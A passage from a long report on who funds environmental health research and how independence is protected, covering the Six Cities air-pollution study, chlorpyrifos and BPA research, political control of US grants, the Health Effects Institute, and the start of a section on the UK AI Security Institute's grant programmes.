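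*An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities* (1993) reported that, after adjusting for smoking and other risks, the death rate was 26% higher (confidence interval 8% to 47%) in the most polluted city, Steubenville, than in the least polluted, Portage. Fine particles, those smaller than 2.5 microns across, had one of the strongest links with mortality. Pollution was associated with deaths from lung cancer and from heart and lung disease, but not with deaths from all other causes taken together. This pattern is consistent with harm from air pollution but also with harm from smoking, so the finding depends heavily on how well the study adjusted for smoking.

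A more basic weakness is that the researchers gave everyone in a city the same pollution figure, so they were in effect comparing six places. Steubenville may have differed from Portage in ways the questionnaires missed, and the researchers conceded that they could not rule this out.

Later studies make it less likely that the result was peculiar to those six places. The table shows the rise in the death rate for every extra 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air, using figures from *Long-term air pollution exposure and cardio-respiratory mortality*.

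| Study | Years of follow-up | Adults | Rise in death rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Cities, original | 1976–1989 | 8,111 | 13% (4% to 23%) |
| Six Cities, extended | 1979–1998 | 8,096 | 16% (7% to 26%) |
| Six Cities, extended again | 1974–2009 | 8,096 | 14% (7% to 22%) |
| American Cancer Society, 51 cities | 1982–1998 | about 500,000 | 6% (2% to 11%) |

(Average levels in the six cities ran from 11 to 30 micrograms. A 13% rise for every 10 micrograms, compounded over that gap of 19, gives 1.13^1.9 = 1.26, which is the 26% of the 1993 paper.)

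The American Cancer Society study found an effect in the same direction but less than half as large. Because the study covered 51 cities, its result depends much less on the peculiarities of any one place.

Researchers also needed daily pollution readings to compare with daily deaths, but most American monitors sampled particles only every sixth day, much like the schedule that frustrated the residents of Norco. Steubenville happened to have decades of daily measurements. Joel Schwartz, an EPA economist on sabbatical at Harvard, used them to show that more people died on days when the air was dirtier.

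### The fight over fine particles

In 1997 the EPA relied on the Six Cities study, among many others, when it set the first American limits on fine particles. *Prevailing winds* (2012), an account in the Harvard School of Public Health's own magazine, says the agency expected the limits to prevent 15,000 early deaths a year. The EPA put the cost at $6bn to $8bn, while industry spokesmen put it in the hundreds of billions.

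The industry-backed group Citizens for a Sound Economy ran advertisements against the limits and sent protesters in white lab coats to Congress with signs demanding Harvard's data. The researchers had promised participants confidentiality and feared that opponents would search the records for anything to attack. They refused to publish the data but gave them to the Health Effects Institute, whose reanalysis confirmed the findings in 2000.

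Other industries' behaviour suggests that the fear was reasonable. *Selected science* describes a 1996 meeting at which consultants advised chromium companies on how to forestall a workplace limit. Their strategy included obtaining the raw data from an EPA-funded study that its researchers had not yet published. *Prevailing winds* reports that a mining-industry group spent years trying to get the data from a study of diesel exhaust and to delay the study's publication. The study, which found a high risk of lung cancer among underground miners, appeared 20 years after it began.

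But the critics also had a point, because the EPA was about to impose billions of dollars in costs based partly on data that outsiders could not check. John Graham, a risk analyst on the same Harvard faculty, approved of the reanalysis but was still asking in 2012 for the data to be made public.

Congress sided with the critics in October 1998. Senator Richard Shelby added a sentence to a budget bill that lets anyone use the Freedom of Information Act to request data from federally funded university research. James Ware of the Six Cities team supports the principle that the public should be able to examine research it has paid for. His colleague Dockery objects that the rule doesn't cover privately funded studies, so a company can demand the data behind a publicly funded study of its emissions without sharing its own.

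The limits survived, and in 2011 the White House Office of Management and Budget estimated that one of the main rules on fine particles brought benefits of at least $19bn a year, against costs of up to $7.3bn. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The life-saving impact of the Six Cities Study* cites an estimate that the study saved hundreds of thousands of lives. That probably gives too much credit to one study, since the EPA had others and the American Cancer Society's would have supported the same conclusion. It is more plausible that the limits came some years earlier because of Six Cities.

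The argument over data returned in 2018, when the EPA proposed to restrict its use of studies whose data the public could not check. By then another team with Harvard members had re-examined the question using Medicare records, which other researchers can also obtain. According to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*, the team found that fine particles raised death rates even below the legal limit, with greater harm to racial minorities and people on low incomes.

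### Community partners and pesticides

Public funders can neglect questions without any pressure from industry. NIEHS did not invite research specifically on chemical mixtures until 1997, according to *Mixture toxicity, cumulative risk, and environmental justice in United States federal policy*, although people outside laboratories are rarely exposed to just one chemical at a time. A future director of the institute had published a study in 1983 showing that a flame retardant was really a mixture of two compounds, one more toxic than the other.

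People who live with a pollutant may notice gaps in research on it before a funder does. *Social Science Collaboration with Environmental Health* reports that by 1995 NIEHS had become the first part of the NIH to offer grants for community-based participatory research, in which residents help plan a study. In 1998 NIEHS and the EPA jointly funded a network of children's environmental health centres. The centres combined long-term studies of pregnant women and their children with projects run alongside local groups.

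The centre at Columbia University studied African American and Dominican families in northern Manhattan and the South Bronx. Its main partner was WE ACT for Environmental Justice, a Harlem group that had campaigned against diesel bus depots in the neighbourhood. WE ACT worked with the researchers to explain their findings to residents and press for policy changes.

Many of these families had cockroaches, and landlords and tenants sprayed heavily. The sprays often contained chlorpyrifos, an organophosphate insecticide that attacks the nervous system. The researchers measured it in umbilical cord blood at birth and tested the children years later. In 2011 Virginia Rauh and her colleagues reported that among 265 seven-year-olds, each standard deviation of extra exposure before birth was associated with an average IQ 1.4% lower and working memory 2.8% lower.

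The EPA had already agreed with manufacturers in 2000 to end most household uses of the insecticide, largely because of animal studies, so the Columbia team could compare babies born before and after the change. Babies born before it weighed less if they had more of the insecticide in their blood, but the link disappeared among those born afterwards, whose exposure was much lower. These results don't prove that the insecticide reduced birth weight, since families who sprayed more may have differed in other ways, and a single blood sample is a crude measure of nine months' exposure.

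Farmers could still use chlorpyrifos, and the studies became part of a long dispute over food crops:

- In 2015 the EPA proposed to end its use on food, and in 2016 it issued an assessment that drew on the Columbia cohort. Its scientific advisers had doubted that the cord-blood measurements could support a precise numerical limit.
- In 2017, under a new administration, it rejected the ban. It later gave as one reason for discounting the findings that Columbia had not handed over its raw data, which the university had withheld to protect participants' privacy.
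- In 2021 a federal appeals court ordered the agency to act, and it ended all food uses. Another appeals court overturned that decision in 2023.
- In December 2024 the EPA proposed to allow the insecticide on 11 crops and end its use on the rest.

California ended nearly all use in 2020 without waiting for the federal government. The federal dispute depended more on changes of government and court orders than on new evidence, so better research alone would probably not have settled it.

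The EPA stopped paying its share of the centres' funding in 2019. NIEHS continued alone with a different type of centre, which concentrates on putting existing findings to use. The timing was poor for a study like Columbia's, whose oldest participants were just reaching adulthood, when researchers could have begun to see whether early exposure had lasting effects. Having two funders did not protect the programme, because either could withdraw and long-term studies are hard to keep going on half the money.

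### One shared study of bisphenol A

Bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in hard plastics and the linings of food cans, can mimic the hormone oestrogen. In 2005, Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes found that 94 of 104 government-funded animal studies reported effects from low doses of BPA, while none of 11 industry-funded studies did. Vom Saal was a leading critic of BPA, and the two groups of studies differed in their methods, so funding may not explain the whole gap.

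Regulators tended to rely on large studies that followed official guidelines, while academics relied on smaller experiments that looked for subtler changes. NIEHS, the National Toxicology Program and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to end the stalemate with a joint project called CLARITY-BPA, in which both sides would study the same animals.

An FDA laboratory in Arkansas gave rats one of five doses of BPA, from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day, and compared them with untreated rats. Some received it only until weaning, others for up to two years. The FDA examined the rats for tumours and other standard signs of toxicity. It also sent animals and tissue from the same colony to more than a dozen university laboratories, which looked at organs such as the brain, the prostate and the ovaries. The samples were coded, and the university researchers had to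 submit their data before learning which rats had received BPA, so neither they nor the FDA could adjust results to suit their views.

In February 2018 the government released a draft of the FDA's part of the study, which found few effects that stood out from normal variation. The FDA concluded that approved uses of BPA were safe. The Endocrine Society, which represents hormone researchers, objected that the university results were not yet available. When those results appeared, several of the university researchers argued that the data showed harm at the lowest dose, which was well below what regulators considered safe.

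Much of the disagreement was about how a poison's effects should change with dose. Toxicologists generally expect a larger dose to do more damage, so an effect at 2.5 micrograms but not at 250 looks to them like chance. Hormone researchers reply that the body responds to hormones at tiny doses and may shut the response down at high ones.

Chance could produce some of these effects. If researchers make 500 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, about 25 will look significant even if BPA has no effect. But chance should spread these false positives evenly over the five doses. Jerrold Heindel and colleagues combined data from eight of the university laboratories in 2020 and found that effects were most common at the lowest dose. Critics of the study also doubted whether the control rats were free of BPA, since an earlier experiment at the same laboratory had found it in its control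 animals. If the controls were contaminated again, that would have hidden real effects.

The two sides had agreed on the rats, the doses and the coding, but not on which results would change their minds, and this limited what the shared study could settle. They might have narrowed the dispute by deciding in advance how many laboratories had to find an effect at the same low dose before everyone would accept it.

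European regulators later took a much stricter position on BPA than the FDA. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut its tolerable daily intake by a factor of 20,000, mainly because of immune effects in mice, and the EU then banned BPA from most materials that touch food.

### The funders' political masters

NIEHS and the EPA belong to the executive branch, so they lack the legal separation that has so far protected PCORI. An administration that dislikes their findings, or has promised to cut regulation, can change what they study.

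The EPA's Office of Research and Development did much of the agency's science, somewhat separately from the officials who write its rules. In July 2025 the EPA announced that it would close the office and set up an Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions under the administrator, Lee Zeldin. Zeldin argued that the reorganisation would save money and focus the agency on its core mission. Scientists who work closer to political appointees may find it harder to publish findings that the appointees dislike.

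NIEHS still operates, but its journal, *Environmental Health Perspectives*, stopped accepting new papers in April 2025 because of doubts about its funding. The institute is also affected by wider problems at the NIH. Truthout's *Don't Be Fooled*, an opinion piece hostile to the administration, cites a University of California office's figure that new competitive NIH grants had fallen by more than half since January 2025. The administration has asked for $41bn for the NIH next year, down from about $47bn now, but Congress has so far rejected such cuts.

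On 16 September 2026 a group of researchers sued the NIH, alleging that it screens grants and applications for 235 terms related to diversity, equity and climate change. If the allegation is true, the screening matters a good deal for exposure research, which often examines who breathes the worst air. For example, a team proposing to follow up the Medicare finding about minorities and poor people would find it hard to avoid discussing equity.

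The administration's broader plan is a rule for nearly all federal grants, which OMB and more than 40 agencies proposed on 29 May 2026. According to Debevoise's *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Grant Administration* (2026), senior appointees would review discretionary awards before agencies issue them, and each award would have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". Agencies would also gain more power to end grants early, including "for convenience".

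In *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), the Office of Management and Budget says the rule is meant to keep agencies from wasting taxpayers' money, ensure that funded work complies with law and policy, and hold recipients to account. It also claims that the rule would reduce paperwork. The administration has defended its earlier research cuts by saying that the government should fund only solid science and must reverse years of misguided priorities, according to Reuters' *Trump seeks to bring US health-research funding under his control* (2026).

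There is a reasonable democratic argument for letting elected governments help set research priorities. Voters elect the president but not peer reviewers, who have their own favourite subjects and blind spots. The Six Cities study came about because Rall, a government official, was trying to answer a question that government energy policy had raised.

But Rall chose a topic and let the researchers find out what was true. An appointee who approves individual studies can see which ones might embarrass the president or an industry that supports him. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) objects that the rule would politicise how grants are chosen and cancelled. The American Institute of Biological Sciences' appeal *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* adds that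 appointees could overrule peer reviewers and that OMB admits it could not quantify the costs.

The power to cancel research may do the most harm to long studies. A study that follows people for 16 years spans four presidential terms. If it had a one in five chance of being cancelled in each term (an invented figure), it would have about a 41% chance of being completed (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and researchers who expect those odds will propose shorter studies.

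### Congress's block and what followed

Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reports that a stopgap spending law, which Trump signed on 2 September, bars OMB from finalising the rule before 11 December. The Senate passed the law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48. These margins overstate opposition to the rule because the law also kept the government open. However, the House had first passed a version without the block, then accepted the Senate's version, which included it.

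Most public comments opposed the rule, but reported totals differ. The Association of American Cancer Institutes' *Statement on Review of NIH Grants by Political Appointees* (2026) reports that 95% of nearly 500,000 comments were opposed, while Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026) gives a total of at least 164,000 comments. One count may include identical form letters that the other leaves out.

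On 19 September, within three weeks of the block, Politico reported that Trump had told his budget director, Russell Vought, to draft an executive order creating a board to decide which NIH grants receive money. Vought and the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, would both sit on it, and its decisions would have to be unanimous, so Vought could have vetoed any grant.

Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, wrote to both men that the order would undermine the intent of the block. She urged the administration to send Congress a bill if it wanted to reform the NIH. On 23 September, Roll Call's *White House drops executive order for tighter NIH purview* (2026) reported, citing one unnamed source, that the White House had dropped the plan.

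The rule has not gone away. In early November more than 100 organisations told Congress that the Education Department and the National Science Foundation had proposed similar rules, and that NASA and the departments of Agriculture, Energy, and Housing and Urban Development were adopting parts of OMB's. The coalition Friends of VA Medical Care and Health Research counted at least seven agencies doing so and asked for a permanent block. According to AIBS, the National Science Foundation has since removed the provisions that were based only on OMB's proposal.

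OMB, meanwhile, kept working on its version. It consulted tribal governments on 9 and 10 November, as it had promised to do before a final decision. MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026) reports that Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, spoke at a conference that week about plans to align grants more closely with the administration's priorities and to clarify who has the final say.

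By 3 December Congress had not agreed on a budget. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that OMB was preparing for another stopgap until 31 March. Unless Congress includes the block in that stopgap, OMB will be free to finalise the rule after 11 December. Democrats will control both chambers from 3 January and may try to restore the block. Until then, researchers planning a ten-year study cannot know who will be able to cancel it.

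## The Health Effects Institute and joint funding with industry

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit in Boston, funds research on air pollution with money from both the EPA and the motor vehicle industry. The industry money gives HEI some protection from a hostile administration, which the EPA's own scientists lack, but it also makes HEI depend on companies whose products cause some of the pollution it studies.

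### Why carmakers and the EPA set up an institute together

In 1977 Congress required vehicle companies to test whether their emissions harmed health. Relations between the companies and the EPA were already poor, and neither believed the other's studies. Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, calls the result "dueling, defensive science". The head of the EPA and the industry's chief executives looked for a better arrangement, and HEI opened in 1980. Its first chair was Archibald Cox, the prosecutor whom President Nixon had fired during Watergate.

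The EPA and the vehicle makers typically contribute similar amounts to HEI's core budget. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* lists 24 manufacturers, including Ford, Toyota and Volkswagen. Foundations, oil companies and others pay for particular projects. No law requires the vehicle makers to contribute, whereas insurers must pay PCORI's fee and drug companies must pay Italy's levy.

Every five years HEI consults its sponsors, scientists, environmental groups and state officials, and writes a research plan. It then invites proposals on topics from the plan, usually once a year. Outside experts assess the proposals, a Research Committee chooses which to fund, and the board gives final approval. Most of the researchers work at universities. When they finish, a separate Review Committee examines their report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses, which HEI publishes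 with the report.

### The firewall

Greenbaum, HEI's president at the time, says that sponsors can suggest priorities but that several rules bar them from selecting, overseeing or reviewing studies.

| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The EPA and the core industry sponsors must both agree to the board, which has no seats for sponsors | One sponsor filling the board with its allies |
| The board appoints the committees without asking the sponsors | Sponsors choosing the scientists who choose the studies |
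| The Research Committee selects studies by competition | A sponsor steering money to a friendly researcher |
| A separate Review Committee judges the results | Scientists going easy on a study they chose |
| HEI has access to all the data, and researchers must report every analysis | Researchers leaving out results that did not fit |
| HEI publishes all results, whether or not they show harm | A sponsor burying bad news |

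HEI also takes no policy positions, which helps its credibility more than its independence. The board worried that if HEI called for a stricter limit, people would read its later findings as a defence of that position.

The rules depend heavily on the board, and each sponsor can in effect veto prospective members. That should keep out partisans of either side, but it may also keep out good scientists who have publicly criticised a carmaker or the EPA. The committees look more clearly independent, since all 20 members of the Research and Review Committees named in the Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) work at universities.

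HEI's newer energy programme, which studies oil and gas drilling, separates sponsors from review less strictly. Its 21 outside peer reviewers in 2025 included employees of ExxonMobil, the American Petroleum Institute and the EPA, all of which fund HEI. Company scientists may notice errors about drilling that academics would miss, and the programme has its own review committee. But their role fits badly with Greenbaum's statement that sponsors take no part in review. The corresponding list for HEI's main air pollution programme includes nobody from a sponsor.

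### Checking the Six Cities study

HEI's best-known project was its reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities study and the larger American Cancer Society study, both of which the EPA had used to justify its 1997 limits on fine particles. Krewski, Burnett and colleagues (2005), in *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study, Part I*, recall that the EPA, industry, non-governmental organisations and members of Congress all called for an independent reanalysis. Industry groups wanted one because they doubted the findings, while the EPA needed support that its opponents would find hard to dismiss.

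HEI chose a team that had not worked on either study, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. Harvard and the American Cancer Society let the team use the original records on condition that it protected participants' privacy. The arrangement was a compromise between keeping the data secret and publishing them, and it depended on both sides trusting the people who would see them.

The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer* describes two stages. In the first, the team checked a sample of the data against the original documents and repeated the original calculations. It found few mistakes, though a programming error had dropped about 1% of the follow-up time in the Six Cities study. The team calculated that the death rate in the most polluted of the six cities was 28% higher than in the least polluted, compared with 26% in the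 original study. For the American Cancer Society study, the difference between the most and least polluted cities was 18% instead of 17%.

Repeating a calculation shows only that the researchers did it correctly. They could still have mistaken the effect of something else for the effect of pollution. Suppose that each year 15 in every 1,000 people with little schooling die, compared with 10 in every 1,000 of those with more, and that air pollution makes no difference (the figures are invented). If 60% of people in a dirty city and 30% in a clean one have little schooling, the death rates are:

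- dirty city: 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 = 13 per 1,000
- clean city: 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 10 = 11.5 per 1,000

The Six Cities study adjusted for each person's education and smoking, but a city's general poverty might still affect everyone who lives there. A dirty city that was also poorer could therefore have a 13% higher death rate than a clean one, even if its air had harmed nobody.

In the second stage, Krewski's team therefore tried other statistical models and added factors such as income, poverty, unemployment, climate and other pollutants. *Non-Chemical Stressors and Cumulative Risk Assessment* reports that in the American Cancer Society data, the social factors did not explain the link between particles and deaths.

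Other tests complicated the original findings. The link was stronger among people with less schooling. It weakened but did not disappear when the team accounted for similarities between neighbouring cities. Sulphur dioxide was also associated with deaths, and including it in the model weakened the link with fine particles. Much of the sulphur dioxide came from burning coal, and the gas forms fine particles in the air, so the two tend to occur together and their effects are hard to separate. The reanalysis made it much less likely that the original results came from miscounting or from overlooking poverty, but it left some doubt about which pollutant did the most damage.

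The EPA kept its limits. Industry groups could no longer argue that nobody independent had checked the numbers, although some still disputed whether fine particles caused the deaths. The dispute over access to the data also continued after the reanalysis. On 1 August 2013, a House committee that had the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer* (2000) among its papers voted to subpoena the EPA for the data behind both studies.

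HEI later paid for a longer follow-up of the American Cancer Society study. According to DieselNet, the follow-up covered 18 years and about 500,000 people in 116 cities. Fine particles were still associated with higher death rates, especially from heart disease caused by narrowed arteries.

### Ozone and very low levels of pollution

The reanalysis began with a result that both sponsors already knew. HEI has also funded studies whose results nobody could confidently predict, including the Multicenter Ozone Study on Older Adults (MOSES).

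Ozone, a main ingredient of smog, irritates the lungs, but it was unclear whether it also harms the heart. People who breathe a lot of ozone often breathe other pollutants too, and ozone levels rise in hot weather, which also strains the heart. To isolate ozone's effect, researchers at three centres ran an experiment with 87 healthy people aged 55 to 70. Each person made three visits to a chamber and spent three hours there each time, exercising on and off. They breathed clean air, air with 70 parts per billion of ozone, and air with 120, in random order. The American limit is 70, averaged over eight hours.

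Ozone slightly reduced the volunteers' lung function, but the researchers found no convincing effect on their hearts or blood vessels. The results, which HEI published in 2017, were more welcome to the car industry than to anyone seeking a tighter limit. But even if three hours of ozone does little to a healthy volunteer, ozone may still be dangerous for someone who has heart disease or who breathes it every summer.

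HEI also chose three teams by competition to study whether fine particles remain harmful at concentrations below the legal limits. The teams examined records covering 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans. The American team's work included the Harvard research on Medicare patients. All three teams found that death rates rose with fine particle concentrations even at low levels. These studies are observational, so they share some of the weaknesses that the reanalysis tested for, but the same pattern appeared in countries with different health systems and different pollution.

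The findings on low particle levels were awkward for both sponsors. They suggested that industry might face tighter limits and that the EPA's existing limits had left people at risk. Both sponsors kept funding the Health Effects Institute (HEI) while it invited further studies of particles near or below current standards.

### Bad news for the sponsors

Other HEI reports have been awkward for the car industry. A 2010 review found strong evidence that traffic pollution makes children's asthma worse. A 2025 HEI study led by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University found that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced adverse birth outcomes. It found little benefit from local measures against traffic congestion. Carmakers pay to meet emission limits, so evidence that the limits work is unwelcome to any that want them loosened.

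The energy programme has also produced unwelcome results. A team led by Meredith Franklin of the University of Toronto found that oil and gas activity was the dominant source of air pollution around its study sites in Texas, New Mexico and Colorado. Another study suggested that Colorado's rule keeping wells 2,000 feet from homes helps limit exposure to harmful levels of pollution. Both drillers opposing a wider gap and residents elsewhere demanding one could cite that finding.

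HEI's work on diesel has been easier for manufacturers to accept, and two of its results could suit a company selling new trucks. In 2015 an HEI panel judged that the long-delayed study of underground miners was sound enough to use in estimating the cancer risk from older diesel engines. HEI also published an experiment in which rats breathed exhaust from a newer engine for up to 30 months without developing more lung tumours.

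The carmakers behaved differently when they had no public partner. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen, which all sponsor HEI, also funded a research group called EUGT. In 2014 it commissioned an experiment in which monkeys breathed exhaust from a Volkswagen, to show how clean modern diesels were. The car contained software that reduced its emissions during laboratory tests. The group never published the results, and Volkswagen apologised after the experiment became public. HEI's rules would have made it difficult for a sponsor to plan such a study and would have required HEI to publish the outcome.

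Still, a list of unwelcome findings is incomplete evidence of independence, since it doesn't show which topics HEI never considered because a sponsor would have objected. A better sign is that sponsors have not retaliated by cutting their funding, at least in the latest accounts, which show industry contributions of about $5.3m in each of the past two years.

### Who decides what to study

Sponsors have the most influence at the start, when HEI writes its five-year plan. According to the current EPA grant description, reproduced on the contracts website HigherGov, HEI will fund research on needs "identified by HEI's public and private sponsors". The independent committees then choose among proposals on those topics, so the firewall does not restore topics left out of the plan.

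This is less worrying when the sponsors disagree, because one may want an answer to a question the other would like to avoid. Joint funding protects much less well when both would rather not know. For instance, a study showing that the EPA had approved a harmful fuel additive recommended by carmakers would embarrass both. Environmental groups could ask HEI to study the additive, and HEI does consult them, but they have no funding to withdraw.

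HEI has taken a step towards wider participation with a newer programme on community health, whose advisory council includes local campaigners from places such as the South Bronx. The council can raise concerns that neither main sponsor shares, but its role is only advisory.

HEI also has good reason to listen to its sponsors. The EPA and the car companies know which rules and technologies are coming, and research is more likely to affect a decision if it arrives before the decision is made. HEI starts its planning with organizations that can fund the research and use the results, whereas many James Lind Alliance priorities never reached a funder. The EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)* lists reanalysing studies "at the center of important policy decisions" among HEI's goals, work that an academic funder might consider too unoriginal to support.

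### Does neutrality delay action?

A company facing an expensive rule will often call for more research, and an institute it partly funds is a respectable place to send the question. The reanalysis took about three years. The delay probably did little harm, because the EPA had set the limits before the reanalysis began and needed several years to build a monitoring network before it could enforce them. The delay would have mattered far more if the EPA had postponed the limits until HEI reported.

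HEI takes no position on policy, which may also help whichever side finds the evidence inconvenient. HealthDay's *EPA May Stop Assessing Health Benefits When Setting Air Pollution Rules* (January 2026) reported that the EPA planned to stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The agency argued that earlier estimates had suggested more precision than the evidence allowed. A spokeswoman said the EPA would still consider health effects. Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, replied that an agency that counts only the costs to industry cannot justify any rule that protects public health.

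HEI has spent decades measuring the effects of these two pollutants, so the change could make its findings count for less when the EPA writes rules. HEI's policy prevents it from campaigning against the change. Speaking out might win back some influence, but a future Congress or car company would then have grounds to call HEI a lobby and less reason to trust it with another disputed study. Scientists outside HEI can use its results to argue against the change.

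### Funding in 2025 and 2026

The government has recently been a less reliable sponsor than industry. The table shows the EPA's core grants to HEI since 2005, not adjusted for inflation. The figures come from EPA records, Environmental Protection's *EPA Awards $25M to Support HEI Research on Air Quality* (2011) and HigherGov.

| Period | EPA core grant | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| April 2005 to March 2010 | $18.8m | $3.8m |
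| Five-year award announced in January 2011 | $25m | $5m |
| April 2015 to March 2020 | $25m | $5m |
| April 2020 to March 2025 | $25m | $5m |
| September 2025 to August 2030 | $15m | $3m |

The latest grant is 40% smaller than the previous one and started five months after it ended. HEI's accounts for the year to June 2025 already show the EPA's core support falling from $4.3m to $2.2m. The agency still provided over half of HEI's total income of $13.3m because it more than doubled its payments for energy research, to $5.1m. Those payments are for studying oil wells, so they do not replace funding for research on traffic.

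HEI spent $2.5m more than it received that year, after a deficit of $2.2m the year before. Its net assets fell from $10.6m to $5.9m over the two years, so it can't run deficits of this size for long. The number of industry sponsors may also be falling. The 2025 annual report names 19 vehicle and engine makers as sponsors, five fewer than the undated list on HEI's website, although total industry contributions hardly changed.

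If industry continues to give about $5.3m a year and the EPA gives $3m, industry will supply nearly two-thirds of their combined contribution. The accounts do not separate carmakers from other companies, so the carmakers' own share may be lower. HEI needs both sponsors for its credibility, so losing either could damage it. It could restore the balance by asking companies to pay less, but it would then have less money for research. Or it could accept the imbalance and rely on the firewall, but critics would then find it easier to call it an industry body.

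Even so, the EPA renewed the grant while it was closing its own research office. Its budget request for 2026, *Fiscal Year 2026 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2025), had proposed cutting air and energy research from $96m to $33.5m. The grant now comes from the office that regulates air pollution, and the federal record links it to the administration's goals of energy dominance and protecting American car jobs. The industry's involvement probably helped HEI survive, since an administration that wants to support carmakers has some reason to keep an institute they help pay for. That would be an advantage of joint funding, but it also means that HEI's public money may depend on its being useful to industry.

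A purely public project fared worse. In autumn 2025 the EPA cancelled a contract with the National Academies, which advise the government on science, for work on the combined effects of pollution and other stresses on communities. The agency gave no public explanation, according to a statement by NYU Law (2026) and environmental lawyers who had requested records about the decision. The two cases differ in too many ways to prove that a second sponsor made the difference.

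Congress has given the EPA more money than the administration requested. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 Appropriations* (2026) reports that Congress gave the agency $8.82bn for fiscal 2026. For 2027, however, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed a 20% cut. Such a cut should affect HEI's new grant less than it would a yearly budget, because the EPA has already committed the full $15m. The remaining risk is cancellation, which the White House budget office's proposed rule on grants would make easier.

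## The UK AI Security Institute's grant programmes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and pays outside researchers to study their risks. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, combines public money with contributions from AI companies, much as the Health Effects Institute combines public money with contributions from carmakers. But the Alignment Project lets its funders score applications, which the Health Effects Institute forbids.

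### Three programmes

AISI announced its Systemic AI Safety Grants at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. They pay for research on what could go wrong as hospitals, banks, transport networks and other essential services adopt AI. The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 and covers AI security more generally, including cyber-attacks and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The Alignment Project followed in July 2025 and supports work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and control (preventing harm even when an AI system tries to cause it).

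| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of award | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1m, sometimes more |
| Open to | Universities, non-profits and businesses | Universities and non-profits | Universities, non-profits and businesses |
| Who made the shortlist | Outside reviewers | AISI | AISI researchers |
| Who made the final choice | AISI, after a panel's advice | AISI | A selection board, after a panel's advice |
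| Help besides money | Meetings with AISI and other grantees | An AISI adviser, sometimes computing | An AISI adviser, computing, investment for companies |

AISI sets the themes for all three programmes and researchers propose the studies, so the funding falls between commissioned and investigator-led, as it does for Italy's drug trials.

More than 300 teams applied for a Systemic grant. According to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, two parts of UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, ran the assessment. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed these, and AISI picked 20. At £200,000 each, the grants cost at most £4m. AISI described them as seed grants, and UK AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) refers to a second phase of funding.

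Under the Challenge Fund's terms, set out in UK AISI's *Grants*, proposals should offer research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Every applicant has a reason to claim this, and AISI would find it hard to check. An AISI researcher, known as a Research Sponsor, helps shortlisted teams improve their proposals. AISI also offers grantees the prospect that it will use their work in its own tests of AI models, so their findings could be put to use sooner than those of most PCORI studies.

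The Alignment Project offers the most support. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced up to £5m in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, so that academics could run experiments they could not normally afford. Companies that apply may receive venture capital in exchange for a stake in the business, while universities and non-profits receive grants.

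### From 800 applications to 60 projects

The Alignment Project began with just over £15m. Its first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, AWS and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and in February 2026 the British government announced at the AI Impact Summit in India that £27m was now available, as Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports. OpenAI contributed £5.6m, nearly half of the extra £12m.

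UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports the results of the first round. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. About 7% of applications succeeded, a similar rate to the Systemic grants. If all £27m went to these projects, the average award was £450,000.

The number of applications is a rough guide to interest in alignment, but some proposals may have been second attempts. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) encouraged teams that had failed to win a Systemic or Challenge Fund grant to try again.

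AISI's own researchers did most of the selecting. Applicants first described the problem and their approach in up to 500 words, and the Research Sponsors assessed these outlines. The sponsors then spent three or four weeks helping the shortlisted teams write full applications. A separate panel reviewed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions. The sponsors did not sit on the final panel, so they could not argue for proposals they had helped to write.

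This rule is sensible, but at least 700 of the 740 or so unsuccessful applications failed before they reached the panel. A question that did not interest AISI's researchers therefore had little chance of independent review. The Systemic grants reversed the order, with outsiders screening applications first and AISI making the final selection.

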